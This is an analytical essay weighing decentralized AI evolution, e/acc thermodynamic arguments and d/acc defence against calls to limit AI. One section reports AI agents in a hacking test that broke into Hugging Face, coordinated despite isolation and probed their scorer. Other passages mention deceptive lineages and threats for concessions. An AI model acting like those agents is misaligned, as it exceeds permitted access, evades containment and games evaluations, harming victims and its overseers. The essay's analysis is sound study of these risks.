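People also have to be able to act on what they learn from comparing lineages, as in Mill's experiments in living. If a self-sustaining lineage compared badly with the others and refused to hand over its share of resources, someone would need the power to take it, which would bring back the enforcer that decentralists fear. Customers can move resources without an enforcer by dropping a product, but only if the lineage still depends on customers.

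### Trade between holders of different values

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by the parties' different moral views. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals, while Paul cares about global poverty but not about animals. He becomes a vegetarian, and in return she gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Both think the deal is worth the small sacrifice. Direct opponents can trade too. If Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control, their donations would roughly cancel out, so both would prefer that the $2,000 went to a charity they agree on.

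Suppose two AI lineages are equally likely to be right, and each owns half the planets and half the energy from the stars. One wants planets full of wildlife, and values all the planets at 10 and all the energy at 1. The other wants to run happy digital minds, and values all the energy at 10 and all the planets at 1. Before trading, each achieves 5.5 out of a possible 11. If they trade so that the first owns all the planets and the second owns all the energy, each achieves 10, or 91 percent of the maximum. Backing either lineage alone would achieve 50 percent of the maximum on average, so splitting the resources is better here even though value is proportional to resources.

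The gain disappears if both lineages want the same resources for the same reasons, as in Lloyd's basic case, where both theories want only the banker's dollars. It is greatest when one side is easily satisfied. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* suggests a possible compromise between people who think a great future must be recognisably human and people who hope for a very different "worthy successor". The first group might settle for the solar system and leave the rest of the galaxy to the second.

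Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that the most likely route to a mostly great future is trade combined with partial agreement on what is right. It assumes that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the achievable value. On that view, diversity alone is a poor safeguard, because several lineages with decent but mistaken values might all fall outside that range. The outcome could still be good if a few lineages had the right values and could trade with the others for what they needed.

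Trade depends on trust, which Ord divides into two kinds. Victoria needs factual trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, and counterfactual trust that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. People might be able to check AI lineages more thoroughly than they can check each other, by inspecting code and records, although this would be harder if systems learn to hide misbehaviour. Counterfactual trust could become a worse problem, because a lineage that can edit its own values could start doing something others hate in order to win concessions for stopping. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that such threats could destroy much of the future's value, or make the future worse than nothing if some lineages carry them out.

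A single authority that gave equal weight to both sets of values could also get the gain in the example, without any trade, by devoting the planets to wildlife and the energy to digital minds. Separate owners do have an advantage over a single authority, because each can refuse a deal it thinks is bad, but only if nobody can take its property.

### Whether competition keeps lineages different

The hedge depends on lineages with different values still existing when they are needed. Selection can shrink the slower-growing ones until little is left, because even a small growth advantage compounds. Suppose the second lineage, which has a 30 percent chance of being right, starts with 30 percent of resources and grows 5 percent faster per generation than the others. After 100 generations it has about 98 percent. With square-root returns, this concentration reduces the value of the arrangement from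 0.61 to about 0.37, which is worse than giving all resources to the lineage most likely to be right from the start.

Ecologists call the extreme case competitive exclusion. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, on the same food, and one drove the other to extinction. But when he paired the losing species with a third, both survived, because one ate bacteria floating in the tube and the other ate yeast at the bottom. Each had its own niche, a way of living in which it competed mostly with its own kind.

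The standard model of competition shows how much separation two AI lineages need for both to survive. Suppose a market has room for 1,000 copies of one lineage alone or 800 of the other alone. Let α be how much a copy of one lineage crowds out the other, relative to how much it crowds out its own. The weaker lineage survives if α is below 800/1,000, or 0.8. At α = 0.5, the populations settle at 800 and 400. At α = 0.9, the weaker lineage dies out.

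Different languages, laws or kinds of work could create niches that preserve variety among AI lineages. A rare lineage may also be safer, because attackers gain more by learning to break a common system than a rare one, much as parasites adapt to the most common host. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 percent of the American maize crop because most of the country's maize shared the same weakness. Distance also preserves variety, since lineages around different stars might hardly compete.

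General-purpose AI makes these niches harder to sustain. A model that can handle medicine, law and customer service in any language raises α for every specialist, and training costs favour developers that can spread them over the most users. The drift towards English-only models that Laufer and colleagues found may mean language niches are already shrinking.

Niches also preserve only the differences that help systems survive in them. A medical model and a gaming model could coexist for centuries while holding the same values. Moral diversity is more secure where customers choose a system for its values, as a religious community might choose an assistant that follows its teachings, but many customers will care more about price.

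### How alike present models are

AI models already compete, so they offer a first test of whether competition produces variety. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests with many good answers, such as requests for a metaphor or a motto. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models and focused on the results for 25. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that encourage variety. The researchers converted the answers into lists of numbers representing their meaning and measured how similar they were. Unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2 for similarity.

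Jiang and colleagues measured how similar AI models' answers to the same request were. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 0.81. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. The researchers suggest that the models may have shared training data or trained on other models' output, but they didn't test either explanation.

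Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any two sensible answers to the same request will look alike by this measure. Someone who compares time to a river and someone who compares it to a thief have different ideas, but both write a short sentence about time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained.

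The reanalysis doesn't show that models are diverse. Rivers appeared in 90 percent of the original time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues checked, and in 80 percent of those they collected from 15 other models. But the river is also an ancient human metaphor for time, and neither team has reliable human answers to compare with the models'. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but suspected that AI had written most of them, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

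They also found that rewording a request can bring out more variety than a model's usual answers suggest. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, although the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. This variety does little for the hedging argument, because varied metaphors from one model can all reflect the same values.

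Neither study measured values, and two models that both compare time to a river could still disagree about animal suffering. Models that choose different metaphors could also share every moral error. But developers who train on similar data and on one another's output may well pass on similar mistakes, in which case extra lineages add little protection against moral error. If the second lineage in the three-lineage example held the same values as the first, the split that seemed to be worth 0.61 would be worth only 0.54.

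### Keeping diversity on purpose

An advocate of limits can reply that a central authority would preserve diversity better than competition does. In the example where one lineage grows 5 percent faster than the others, the authority could keep each lineage's share constant by taking about 3.3 percent of the faster lineage's resources each generation and dividing them among the rest. It wouldn't have to ban any lineage or decide which one was right.

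Central planners have preserved variety before. Norway's seed vault on Svalbard stores duplicates of crop seeds from around the world, and in 2015 researchers withdrew some to replace a collection they could no longer use because of the war in Syria. In 2019 a single company, Google DeepMind, designed a whole league of competing players to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Some players existed only to find weaknesses in others, and the league kept old versions so that new ones would still be able to beat them.

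DeepMind, however, knew what winning meant and could tell which players were useful. An authority that wants to protect against its own moral errors must support lineages it believes are wrong, including some it finds offensive, and judge them by standards that may contain the same errors. Its officials would be tempted to keep only a variety of views close to their own.

Decentralists therefore object that the authority would choose which differences to tolerate. England's Toleration Act of 1689 let many Protestant dissenters worship freely, but excluded Catholics and anyone who denied the Trinity. Democracies can also be selective about what they tolerate. Forethought worries that a majority might ban the best goods, and notes that most rich countries have outlawed MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who values only pleasure might consider the best things money can buy.

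A partly intolerant authority could still hedge fairly well. If it banned the lineage with a 20 percent chance of being right and split everything between the other two in proportion to their chances, the result would be worth 0.58 with square-root returns, close to the 0.61 from including all three and well above the 0.37 from letting the fastest grower take over. The comparison favours the decentralist only if the authority bans much more than this, or if niches keep competing lineages alive. Permitting just one lineage yields 0.50 if the authority picks the likeliest and 0.20 if it picks the least likely.

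A constitution could leave the authority less to decide by capping each lineage's share of resources, regardless of its values. But a lineage near the cap could split into several that looked independent and shared the same goals. To prevent this, officials would have to examine the lineages' values to judge whether they really differed.

The hedging argument does not require AI systems to replicate on their own. Companies, religious communities and countries could still direct lineages with different values under a narrow ban on autonomous replication. Central control of all copying is harder to reconcile with the argument, because a community that wanted an unpopular kind of AI would need permission from people who thought it was a mistake.

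## Thermodynamic arguments for letting AI evolve freely

Someone who wants many AI lineages as a hedge against moral error still has to show that competition would produce good results. Some supporters of e/acc think physics largely settles the matter. Beff Jezos, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), argues that free evolution continues a tendency built into matter itself. Beff Jezos is the pen name of Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the computing company Extropic. His argument has five steps:

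1. When an outside source keeps supplying matter with energy, the matter tends to reorganize itself into forms that absorb the energy and release it as heat.
2. Life began in this way. Living things multiply because more copies use up energy faster, so evolution is a special case of the same process.
3. Intelligence helps living things find energy and other resources. Companies and states do this on a larger scale, and capitalism directs resources to the ones that do it well.
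4. The universe therefore favours futures with larger and smarter civilizations.
5. People should follow this tendency, which Verdon calls the "will of the universe", and speed it up instead of trying to control it from above.

On this view, rules that restrict how AI systems copy themselves or compete obstruct the process that produced life. Verdon has no particular loyalty to biological life, and he thinks intelligence will need non-biological bodies to reach the stars. He therefore cares less than Hanson does about whether AI successors count as humanity's heirs. He also tells readers not to worry about intelligent systems that feel nothing, because he expects conscious ones to outcompete them.

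### The debt to Nick Land

Verdon notes that the British philosopher Nick Land had already described capitalism as a form of intelligence. Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* contrasts a thermostat, which corrects any departure from a set temperature, with capitalism, under which trade and industry each make the other grow faster. Land thinks this runaway process has no purpose except to grow. He calls it "inherently nihilistic" and describes mankind as its "temporary host, not its master". In 1994 he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", a line d'Ancona quotes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*.

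Verdon keeps Land's runaway process but expects it to produce a flourishing civilization, and he asks people to help it along. Writers closer to the older tradition dislike the change. In *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), Xenogothic complains that e/acc has removed the revolutionary sentiment that accelerationism once expressed. Vincent Lê, in *The No-Human Future*, rejects the hope that new technologies will bring humanity close to paradise. Land's version is more consistent in one respect, because growth for its own sake would not obviously give people what they want, though this also leaves people without a reason to welcome it.

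### What England showed about self-replication

The physics in the first two steps comes from Jeremy England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It starts from the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of a system and its surroundings does not fall on average. Entropy roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements would look the same to an observer. Living things can build orderly bodies because the heat and waste they release raise the entropy around them by at least as much as building those bodies lowers it.

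The second law of thermodynamics sets the direction of change, but not its speed or route. Burning petrol raises entropy, but a can of petrol may sit in a garage for years if nothing ignites it.

In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks derived a more exact relation. A sequence of microscopic events that releases heat Q is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as the same sequence in reverse, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. For example, a rolling ball slows down as friction warms the floor, but a warm floor practically never sets a ball rolling. The relation compares a process with its own reverse, so by itself it does not show which of two different futures is more likely.

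England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, used similar reasoning to find the minimum heat that something must release to copy itself. If g is the rate at which it makes copies, and δ is the rate at which a copy falls back into exactly the ingredients it came from, then

entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g/δ),

with entropy measured in units of k. Copying faster, or making more durable copies, therefore has a higher minimum cost. England's example was an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and lasts about four years. It must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts so much longer that the same reaction would have to release 16, so DNA could not copy itself in this way.

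England also estimated that the bacterium *E. coli* releases less than three times the minimum heat required for its growth rate and durability. The figures in the version he published in 2013 imply about five times the minimum.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, disputes the usual interpretation of this result. Bacteria die by breaking down into other things, not by turning back into the sugar and oxygen they consumed, and the speed of this breakdown has no general connection to the heat released in copying. If δ is the actual death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, the formula gives a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy, but the bacterium produces about 330 billion. Kolchinsky also proves that nothing can both multiply and revert to its original ingredients at fixed rates per individual. He accepts England's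 general method and rejects only this application of it.

Even on the standard reading, the formula only limits how fast a system can grow for a given amount of dissipation. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) explains that higher dissipation "allows higher growth rates", but this doesn't mean that a system that dissipates more will grow faster.

### What dissipative adaptation predicts

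Verdon relies more on a later idea, which England named dissipative adaptation in 2015. A child on a swing goes higher when the pushes match the swing's natural rhythm. Similarly, some arrangements of particles absorb more energy than others from the same outside force. The extra energy can carry the particles over a barrier into a new arrangement. If they then lose that energy as heat, they can't easily return to the old one. Over time, changes that followed strong absorption tend to accumulate, even if nothing in the system copies itself.

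Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, give a formula for comparing two possible outcomes, B and C:

ln(P_B/P_C) = ΔS + ln(r_B/r_C) + ΔΨ − ΔΦ,

where P is the probability of each outcome and Δ means the value for B minus the value for C. S measures how many microscopic versions an outcome has, and r is the chance of returning from it to the starting point. A high r favours an outcome because low barriers make travel easier in both directions. Ψ is the average heat released on the way, and Φ is a penalty for unreliability, which grows as the heat varies more from one run to the next.

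If the variation follows a bell curve, Φ is half the variance. Suppose the route to B releases 10 units of heat on average, with a standard deviation of 2, while the route to C releases 12, with a standard deviation of 4. Subtracting Φ leaves 8 for B and 4 for C. If the outcomes are otherwise equal, B is about 55 times as likely as C, although its route releases less heat on average. But if C has 22,000 times as many microscopic versions as B, C is about 400 times as likely. Perunov and colleagues state that their theory doesn't predict that systems will maximize average dissipation.

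The simplest example is a particle that can jump left or right over equal barriers. An outside force raises and lowers the energy of the left-hand state and its barrier together. If the barriers are 10 thermal units high, the particle is about 148 times as likely to jump left as right at the most favourable moment, and the jump releases heat. In this example, adaptation means only that the particle usually ends up on the left.

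Later work has given the idea some support in small systems. In 2017 England and two colleagues simulated particles that could form and break bonds while a regular force pushed them. The particles formed structures that resonated with the force, and absorbing energy from it helped stabilize these structures. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) found that the most likely state of a simple quantum system was the one reached by absorbing the most energy. But *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems* (2022) found that such systems can also avoid energy. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (March 2026) still used a small model and described dissipative adaptation as a hypothesis.

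England was cautious about the idea from the start, writing in 2015 that it should seem "too simple an idea to be true". A commenter pointed this out under *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post that examines e/acc's use of his work. According to Nautilus' *How Do You Say Life in Physics* (2016), England avoids words such as "consciousness" because he finds them too loaded. Verdon, by contrast, suggests that consciousness appears once intelligence reaches a certain scale. England's formulas don't refer to consciousness, so they can't support Verdon's claim that unfeeling systems will lose to conscious ones.

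### From particles to civilizations

The physics also gives no reason to expect ever greater intelligence. A forest fire absorbs fuel, releases heat and starts new fires without becoming more intelligent. An electric heater may use 2,000 watts and a human brain about 20, so the heater dissipates a hundred times as much energy per second. A more efficient AI chip does the same calculation with less heat, so it would be worse than the chip it replaced if dissipation were the goal.

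The LessWrong post applies the theory to whole planets. Earth absorbs sunlight and radiates nearly all of that energy back into space as heat, whether or not plants and animals use it first. Mercury is smaller but closer to the Sun, so it receives roughly as much solar energy in total, yet nothing lives there. To explain the difference, a scientist has to study each planet's chemistry and temperature. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's derivation but argues that it offers little help with such questions.

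Claims about the whole universe are weaker still, because England's theory applies to matter that receives energy from outside, and the universe has no known outside source. Producing entropy is also a poor guide to what people should want. According to the post's calculations, dropping nutrients into a black hole of realistic size would create far more entropy than feeding them to bacteria, so a civilization that wanted to produce as much entropy as possible should apparently destroy itself in one.

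Natural selection doesn't guarantee progress towards intelligence either. In an 1893 lecture at Oxford, the biologist T. H. Huxley pointed out that "fittest" means best suited to current conditions. If the Earth cooled enough, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. AI lineages could similarly become simpler if small, cheap systems spread faster than more intelligent ones.

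### Why a tendency is not a reason

Even if physics did favour larger and smarter civilizations, Verdon would still need a reason for people to help. His last step moves from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how one follows from the other, which David Hume observed in 1740 was common among writers on morality.

Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, made the same objection to people who drew moral lessons from evolution. He argued that thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do. In his view, society makes moral progress by resisting the struggle for existence, for example by helping people who would otherwise die. One reader of the *Notes* made a similar point by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because he believes the universe wants her nutrients back.

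A supporter of e/acc can fill the gap by adding that intelligence and growth are good in themselves. This view is coherent, and many people partly share it. But the moral argument then depends on the added claim instead of on thermodynamics, and that claim gives a reason to check what free evolution produces. Someone who values intelligence because it lets beings understand and enjoy the world should oppose competition that leads to Bostrom's mindless outsourcers, however much energy they capture.

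The argument also faces a dilemma over whether the tendency is inevitable. If nobody can resist it, campaigning for it is pointless, and e/acc has nothing to fear from limits on AI. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* compares this case to falling from an aeroplane, where nobody can choose whether to obey gravity. If people can resist the tendency, they need a reason to go along with it.

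Verdon might answer that people can't stop the process but can change its speed, which would fit his stated aim of accelerating it. This explains how campaigning could have an effect, but he still has to show that arriving sooner is better. Delay does harm, since people die of diseases that better technology might cure. That harm has to be weighed against the risk of the transition going badly, and thermodynamics doesn't determine how much weight each deserves.

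A proponent of the thermodynamic argument might also say that anyone who resists AI evolution will lose to those who don't. That may be a good reason for a single country to keep up with its rivals, but it doesn't show that their competition will lead to a good outcome. Advocates of limits describe this same situation as an evolutionary future.

Land largely avoids the dilemma because he offers little advice. He thinks change is outrunning people's ability to make decisions, so "events increasingly just happen". Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* objects that even his bleak vision is too optimistic, because it assumes history has a fixed destination.

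### The case without physics

The *Notes* also contain a better argument, which doesn't depend on entropy. Officials have to govern a complicated society with simple models, using information that loses detail as it moves up a hierarchy. This resembles Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge. Verdon adds that mistakes or corruption at the top of a hierarchy can damage everything below. When many groups try different things, some will avoid the mistake, and others can copy them.

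The history of Soviet biology supports his argument. In 1948 the Soviet authorities endorsed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and biologists who disagreed lost their jobs. Scientists in other countries kept working on genetics and soon discovered the structure of DNA. Soviet genetics began to recover only in the mid-1960s. If one authority had governed biology everywhere, the error might have lasted much longer.

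Trying many designs can also work better than carefully choosing one. Suppose a regulator approves a single AI tutor design that has a 40 percent chance of working well. If ten companies instead try independent designs, each with a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one works well is about 65 percent.

A society that forbids such experiments may also fall behind. Japan's rulers tightly restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries. In 1853 American warships arrived that Japan could not match, and it soon had to open its ports. The risk of falling behind is the strongest reason for a country to reject limits that its rivals won't accept. It is a weaker reason to reject limits that everyone keeps, so the argument depends on whether governments can enforce them. A country that falls behind can also catch up, as Japan did when it became an industrial power within a few decades.

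Verdon supports the case for variety with a theorem the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the theorem's simplest form, selection raises a population's average growth factor in each period by the variance in growth factors divided by their average. If half of all AI systems grow by 20 percent a month and half by 10 percent, the average growth rate rises from 15 percent to about 15.2 percent in the first month. If the two rates are 25 and 5 percent, the average rises about four times as much.

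However, fitness in this theorem means only how fast something multiplies, so a deceptive system that spreads quickly raises average fitness. Selection also reduces the variation it acts on, so competition can weaken the adaptability that Verdon wants to preserve. With growth rates of 20 and 10 percent, for example, the variance falls by about 60 percent in two years.

Trial and error, like Mill's experiments in living, works only if failures stay small and people can stop them. If each of ten independent AI projects has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that affects everyone, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 10 percent. The successful projects can't make up for such a disaster by setting a good example.

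Verdon's own comparison of civilization to a living organism also suggests that a healthy civilization might need some limits on replication among its parts. Animals survive partly because their bodies restrict how often most cells divide. When a cell lineage escapes these controls and evolves freely, the result is cancer. The comparison doesn't favour strict control of everything, though, because an animal that prevented all cell division would also die.

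### What survives of e/acc

The founders' later statements rely less on physics than the *Notes* do. In a 2024 debate with Connor Leahy, who campaigns for stricter controls on AI, Verdon reportedly denied that e/acc aims to maximize entropy. That position avoids the black hole problem, but it requires people to decide which uses of energy are worthwhile.

The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that Verdon and another founder, who writes as Bayeslord, have repeatedly supported work on aligning AI with human welfare. Bayeslord called reliability engineering "valuable work". Both object mainly to letting fear guide technology and to people who use that fear to gain power. This position is compatible with some rules. Aircraft makers, for example, compete with each other but must show regulators that a new design is safe before it carries passengers.

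Verdon has also described e/acc as a framework that others can "fork", or adapt to their own purposes, according to Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023). The essay counts d/acc as one such fork, though Buterin and Verdon later debated how much they disagree. If people can adapt the framework to different goals, then physics doesn't determine those goals. Turing Church is sympathetic to e/acc but thinks explaining life and consciousness will require new physics.

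A preference for growth remains, along with a serious argument against putting one authority in charge of AI. The *Notes* suggest acting on that argument by creating many "network states" with different rules, which would compete for members and money. People could leave a badly run state, and others could copy the ones that worked. Such a system could compare many policies on medical AI, education or open-weight models. It would be a poor way to test allowing autonomous replication, because software that escaped from one state could copy itself into all the others.

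## What divides decentralists from advocates of limits

The two sides share more values than a reader might expect from their arguments. Hanson thinks it would be bad if AI killed everyone, and Carlsmith, who favours restraint in AI development, fears that international limits would concentrate power. They disagree largely about what each policy would lead to, and evidence could in principle settle that question. Evidence alone can't settle their disagreement about how much weight to give human survival, present values and the welfare of AI successors.

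Assadi's three conditions put the factual questions in order. Competition decides the future only if selection is strong enough to matter and the world has no strong defensive advantage, no strong coordination and no world government. Suppose two people both see an 80 percent chance of no world government and, in that case, a 70 percent chance of no strong coordination. If one thinks a strong defensive advantage is 10 percent likely and the other thinks it is 80 percent likely, their lower bounds on the chance of an evolutionary future are about 50 and 11 percent. Someone who thinks competition has only a 30 percent chance of deciding the future when all three are missing would lower the 50 percent to 15 percent.

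| Question | What should move a decentralist towards limits | What should move an advocate away from them |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does selection act on AI systems? | Harmful traits spread through lineages and survive retraining | Buyers and developers keep removing such traits, generation after generation |
| Can defence keep pace with attack? | Breaking into well-kept systems gets cheaper faster than protecting them does | Escaped agents soon die out in realistic tests, with nobody directing the defence |
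| Do partial limits work? | States keep a narrow agreement and verify it without wide powers | Cheating is common, or each rule soon needs a wider one |
| Which failures can people undo? | Defenders can't clear a harmless test lineage from their own machines | Temporary powers over AI outlast their purpose |
| How much do human survival and present values count? | Evidence that AI successors would feel nothing | Evidence that they would flourish, if the advocate counts their welfare |

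### Measuring selection

Advocates of limits expect harmful traits to help AI systems spread and to pass from one version to the next. Sceptics such as Boudry and Friederich expect buyers to reject those traits. Animal breeders have a simple equation for this:

Δz = h²S.

Here S is the difference between the average for parents, weighted by their number of descendants, and the population average. Heritability, h², is the fraction of that difference that the descendants keep, and Δz is the change in the average from one generation to the next. Suppose AI models average 20 on a scale of deceptiveness, and the average weighted by descendants is 24, so S is 4. If descendants keep half the difference, h² is 0.5 and the next generation averages 22. If retraining removes the trait each time, h² is zero and the average stays at 20, no matter how well deceptive models sell.

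Researchers could estimate both quantities by testing models across the family trees that Laufer and colleagues traced. If models averaged one direct descendant each and the counts varied only by chance, comparing 3,200 deceptive models with 3,200 honest ones could detect a 5 percent difference in how often developers build on them. Actual counts vary much more, because most models have no descendants and a few have a great many. If the variance were a hundred times larger, the study would need 320,000 models in each group, together about a third of the models Laufer and colleagues covered. It would also have to separate the effect of deceptiveness from that of quality, since developers may build on a deceptive model because it writes good code.

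### What the Hugging Face incident shows

Both sides can find support in the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

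METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR concluded that the attackers seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

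Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who favours limits, discussed the incident before METR reported, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He treats it as a search for an answer key, an explanation that METR's findings make doubtful. His main point, which doesn't depend on the motive, is that researchers had already seen each element of the incident separately, and that agents with longer-term goals would fail far more ambitiously. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not if companies keep racing.

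A decentralist can answer that the agents came from OpenAI, one of the most powerful laboratories in the world, so concentrating AI in such laboratories does not guarantee safety. Hugging Face, the victim, also disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. This favours having many independent defenders, although Hugging Face noticed the attack only after it had become a target.

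The incident is strong evidence about containment and cooperation but very weak evidence about selection. OpenAI started the agents, and the 700 attackers were recruited to a project, not descended from the first agent to join. If OpenAI had built its next model only from the attackers, the selection differential (S) would have been large, because all the parents would have joined the attack, compared with 58 percent of the agents overall. But if all the agents ran on the same parameters, the attackers had no distinct traits to pass on, so heritability (h²) would have been zero.

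Such behaviour could still become an inherited trait if agents that manipulated the scorer got higher marks and OpenAI trained later models to imitate high-scoring runs. Evidence that it had become more common in later models, even after developers tried to remove it, should worry a decentralist. An advocate of limits should be reassured if it disappeared after one round of retraining and didn't return in tests that the models couldn't recognize as tests.

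### Two decentralists and the question of steering

Even strong selection might not decide the outcome if people can change what it rewards. Buterin and Verdon debated this in March 2026 on a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to the show notes, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), the central question was whether humans can steer acceleration.

Verdon and Buterin both distrust central authority and don't want one body to run AI, but they disagree about whether to steer technological growth. In his *Notes*, Verdon treats growth as a tendency of matter itself and doubts that officials know enough to direct it. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argues that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that maximizing profit won't automatically lead to the right direction. In a February 2026 post quoted in Coinspeaker's *Vitalik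 Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026), he favours "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration of the arrow".

Solar power suggests that societies can steer a technology without banning it. From 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, which helped create a mass market, and the price of panels fell by roughly 90 percent during the 2010s. Nuclear power shows that societies can also hold a technology back. When commenters on a post by Hanson asked which big changes societies had blocked indefinitely, someone who appears to be Hanson replied that nuclear energy was the classic example. Someone objected that the United States has 94 working reactors and France has 57, and the response was that nuclear energy's potential was vastly larger.

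Assadi also cites nuclear power as an example of countries keeping restrictions that seem to put them at a competitive disadvantage. But he warns against reading too much into recent history, because new technology keeps changing which practices are competitive, and selection rarely has time to eliminate the others. If technological change slowed, practices that had survived for decades might start to disappear. Thirty years of successful steering is therefore good evidence that steering is possible, but much weaker evidence that it can continue for the next thousand years.

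### How d/acc is meant to work

The "d" in d/acc stands mainly for defensive, but also for decentralized, democratic and differential. Differential here means speeding up some technologies relative to others. As Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observed, it combines ideas that people often think are in tension. Buterin divides defensive technologies into four classes:

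| Class | What it protects against | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical defence | War, disasters and loss of supplies | Local solar power, satellite internet, shelters |
| Small-scale physical defence | Disease | Air filters, early detection, fast vaccines |
| Cyber defence | Attacks that most people would agree are attacks | Secure chips, software with mathematical proofs of correctness |
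| Information defence | Deception, where people disagree about who is deceiving whom | Crowd-written fact checks, prediction markets |

The programme has grown since then. Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), part of a one-day summit on d/acc, lists decentralized AI, brain technology and longevity among the programme's fields. The programme includes brain technology because Buterin hopes faster links between brains and computers would help people keep up with AI. Hanson sat on the panel with him.

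Disease is the clearest example of how partial defenses can combine. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. Cleaner air prevents 40 percent of infections, early testing prevents 30 percent of the remainder, and a quick vaccine halves what is left. Each person then infects 3 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.63 others, so the outbreak dies out without a lockdown, though no single measure would have been enough. Buterin predicts, according to Bitcoinist, that open-source air monitoring and instantly updated vaccine code could turn a disease five times worse than Covid into a non-issue.

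Buterin also expects defence to improve politics, because small groups can stay independent when defence is easy, whereas people look for a strong protector when attack is easy. He contrasts island powers, which he thinks tend towards trade and openness, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. The contrast is loose, since Britain, an island, once ruled about a quarter of the world's land. But the general mechanism is plausible, and it is a practical form of Assadi's third condition.

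The market won't supply enough defence by itself. A shop that filters its air protects people who never pay for the filter, so d/acc needs at least enough coordination to fund defence deliberately. It also needs governments to let powerful tools spread. Leicht suspects that what makes AI economically useful also makes it militarily useful, which would give governments a reason to keep the best systems under central control.

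### Attacks that nobody can block

The most serious objection to d/acc is that some attacks have no good defence. After eight decades, no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, so nuclear powers rely on the threat of retaliation instead. That threat works poorly against an attacker that has nothing to lose or can't be located, and an escaped AI system might be such an attacker. Defence also has to be almost perfect when a single successful attack would be disastrous. If a system stops 99 percent of attacks, the chance that at least one of 300 attacks gets through is about 95 percent.

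Software may be easier to defend than cities. Suppose a program gains 20 new security flaws a month, and its owners find and fix 5 percent of the existing flaws each month. The number of flaws settles at 20/0.05, or 400. If AI helps them fix 50 percent a month, it settles at 40. Attackers can use the same AI to look for flaws, but there are fewer to find. This helps owners who update their software quickly, but does little for a hospital that can't switch off its old machines. The argument doesn't apply to human bodies, because people can't update them every month.

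Defence against attack also doesn't stop a group from losing customers. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may be safe from hackers and still go bankrupt. Assadi suggests that some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. The islanders could ignore competitors because they needed nothing from outside. To protect values that slow growth, d/acc would have to give people secure control of land, energy and computing power as well as defences against attack.

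The best evidence would come from regularly comparing the cost of breaking into a well-maintained system with the cost of protecting one as AI models improve. If attack became ten times cheaper with each generation of models and defence only twice as cheap, decentralists who rely on d/acc should look for other safeguards. If the gap stayed constant or narrowed, advocates of limits would lose one of their main reasons for wanting a central enforcer.

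### Whether partial limits hold

Decentralists often expect a partial limit either to fail or to grow into a broad one. Advocates think a limited agreement can help even if some people break it, except for Müller and colleagues, who demand perfect control. The least demanding limit is what Carlsmith calls burning a lead, in which the leading developer slows down and uses its advantage to work on safety. This requires no authority, but the slowdown can last only as long as the lead.

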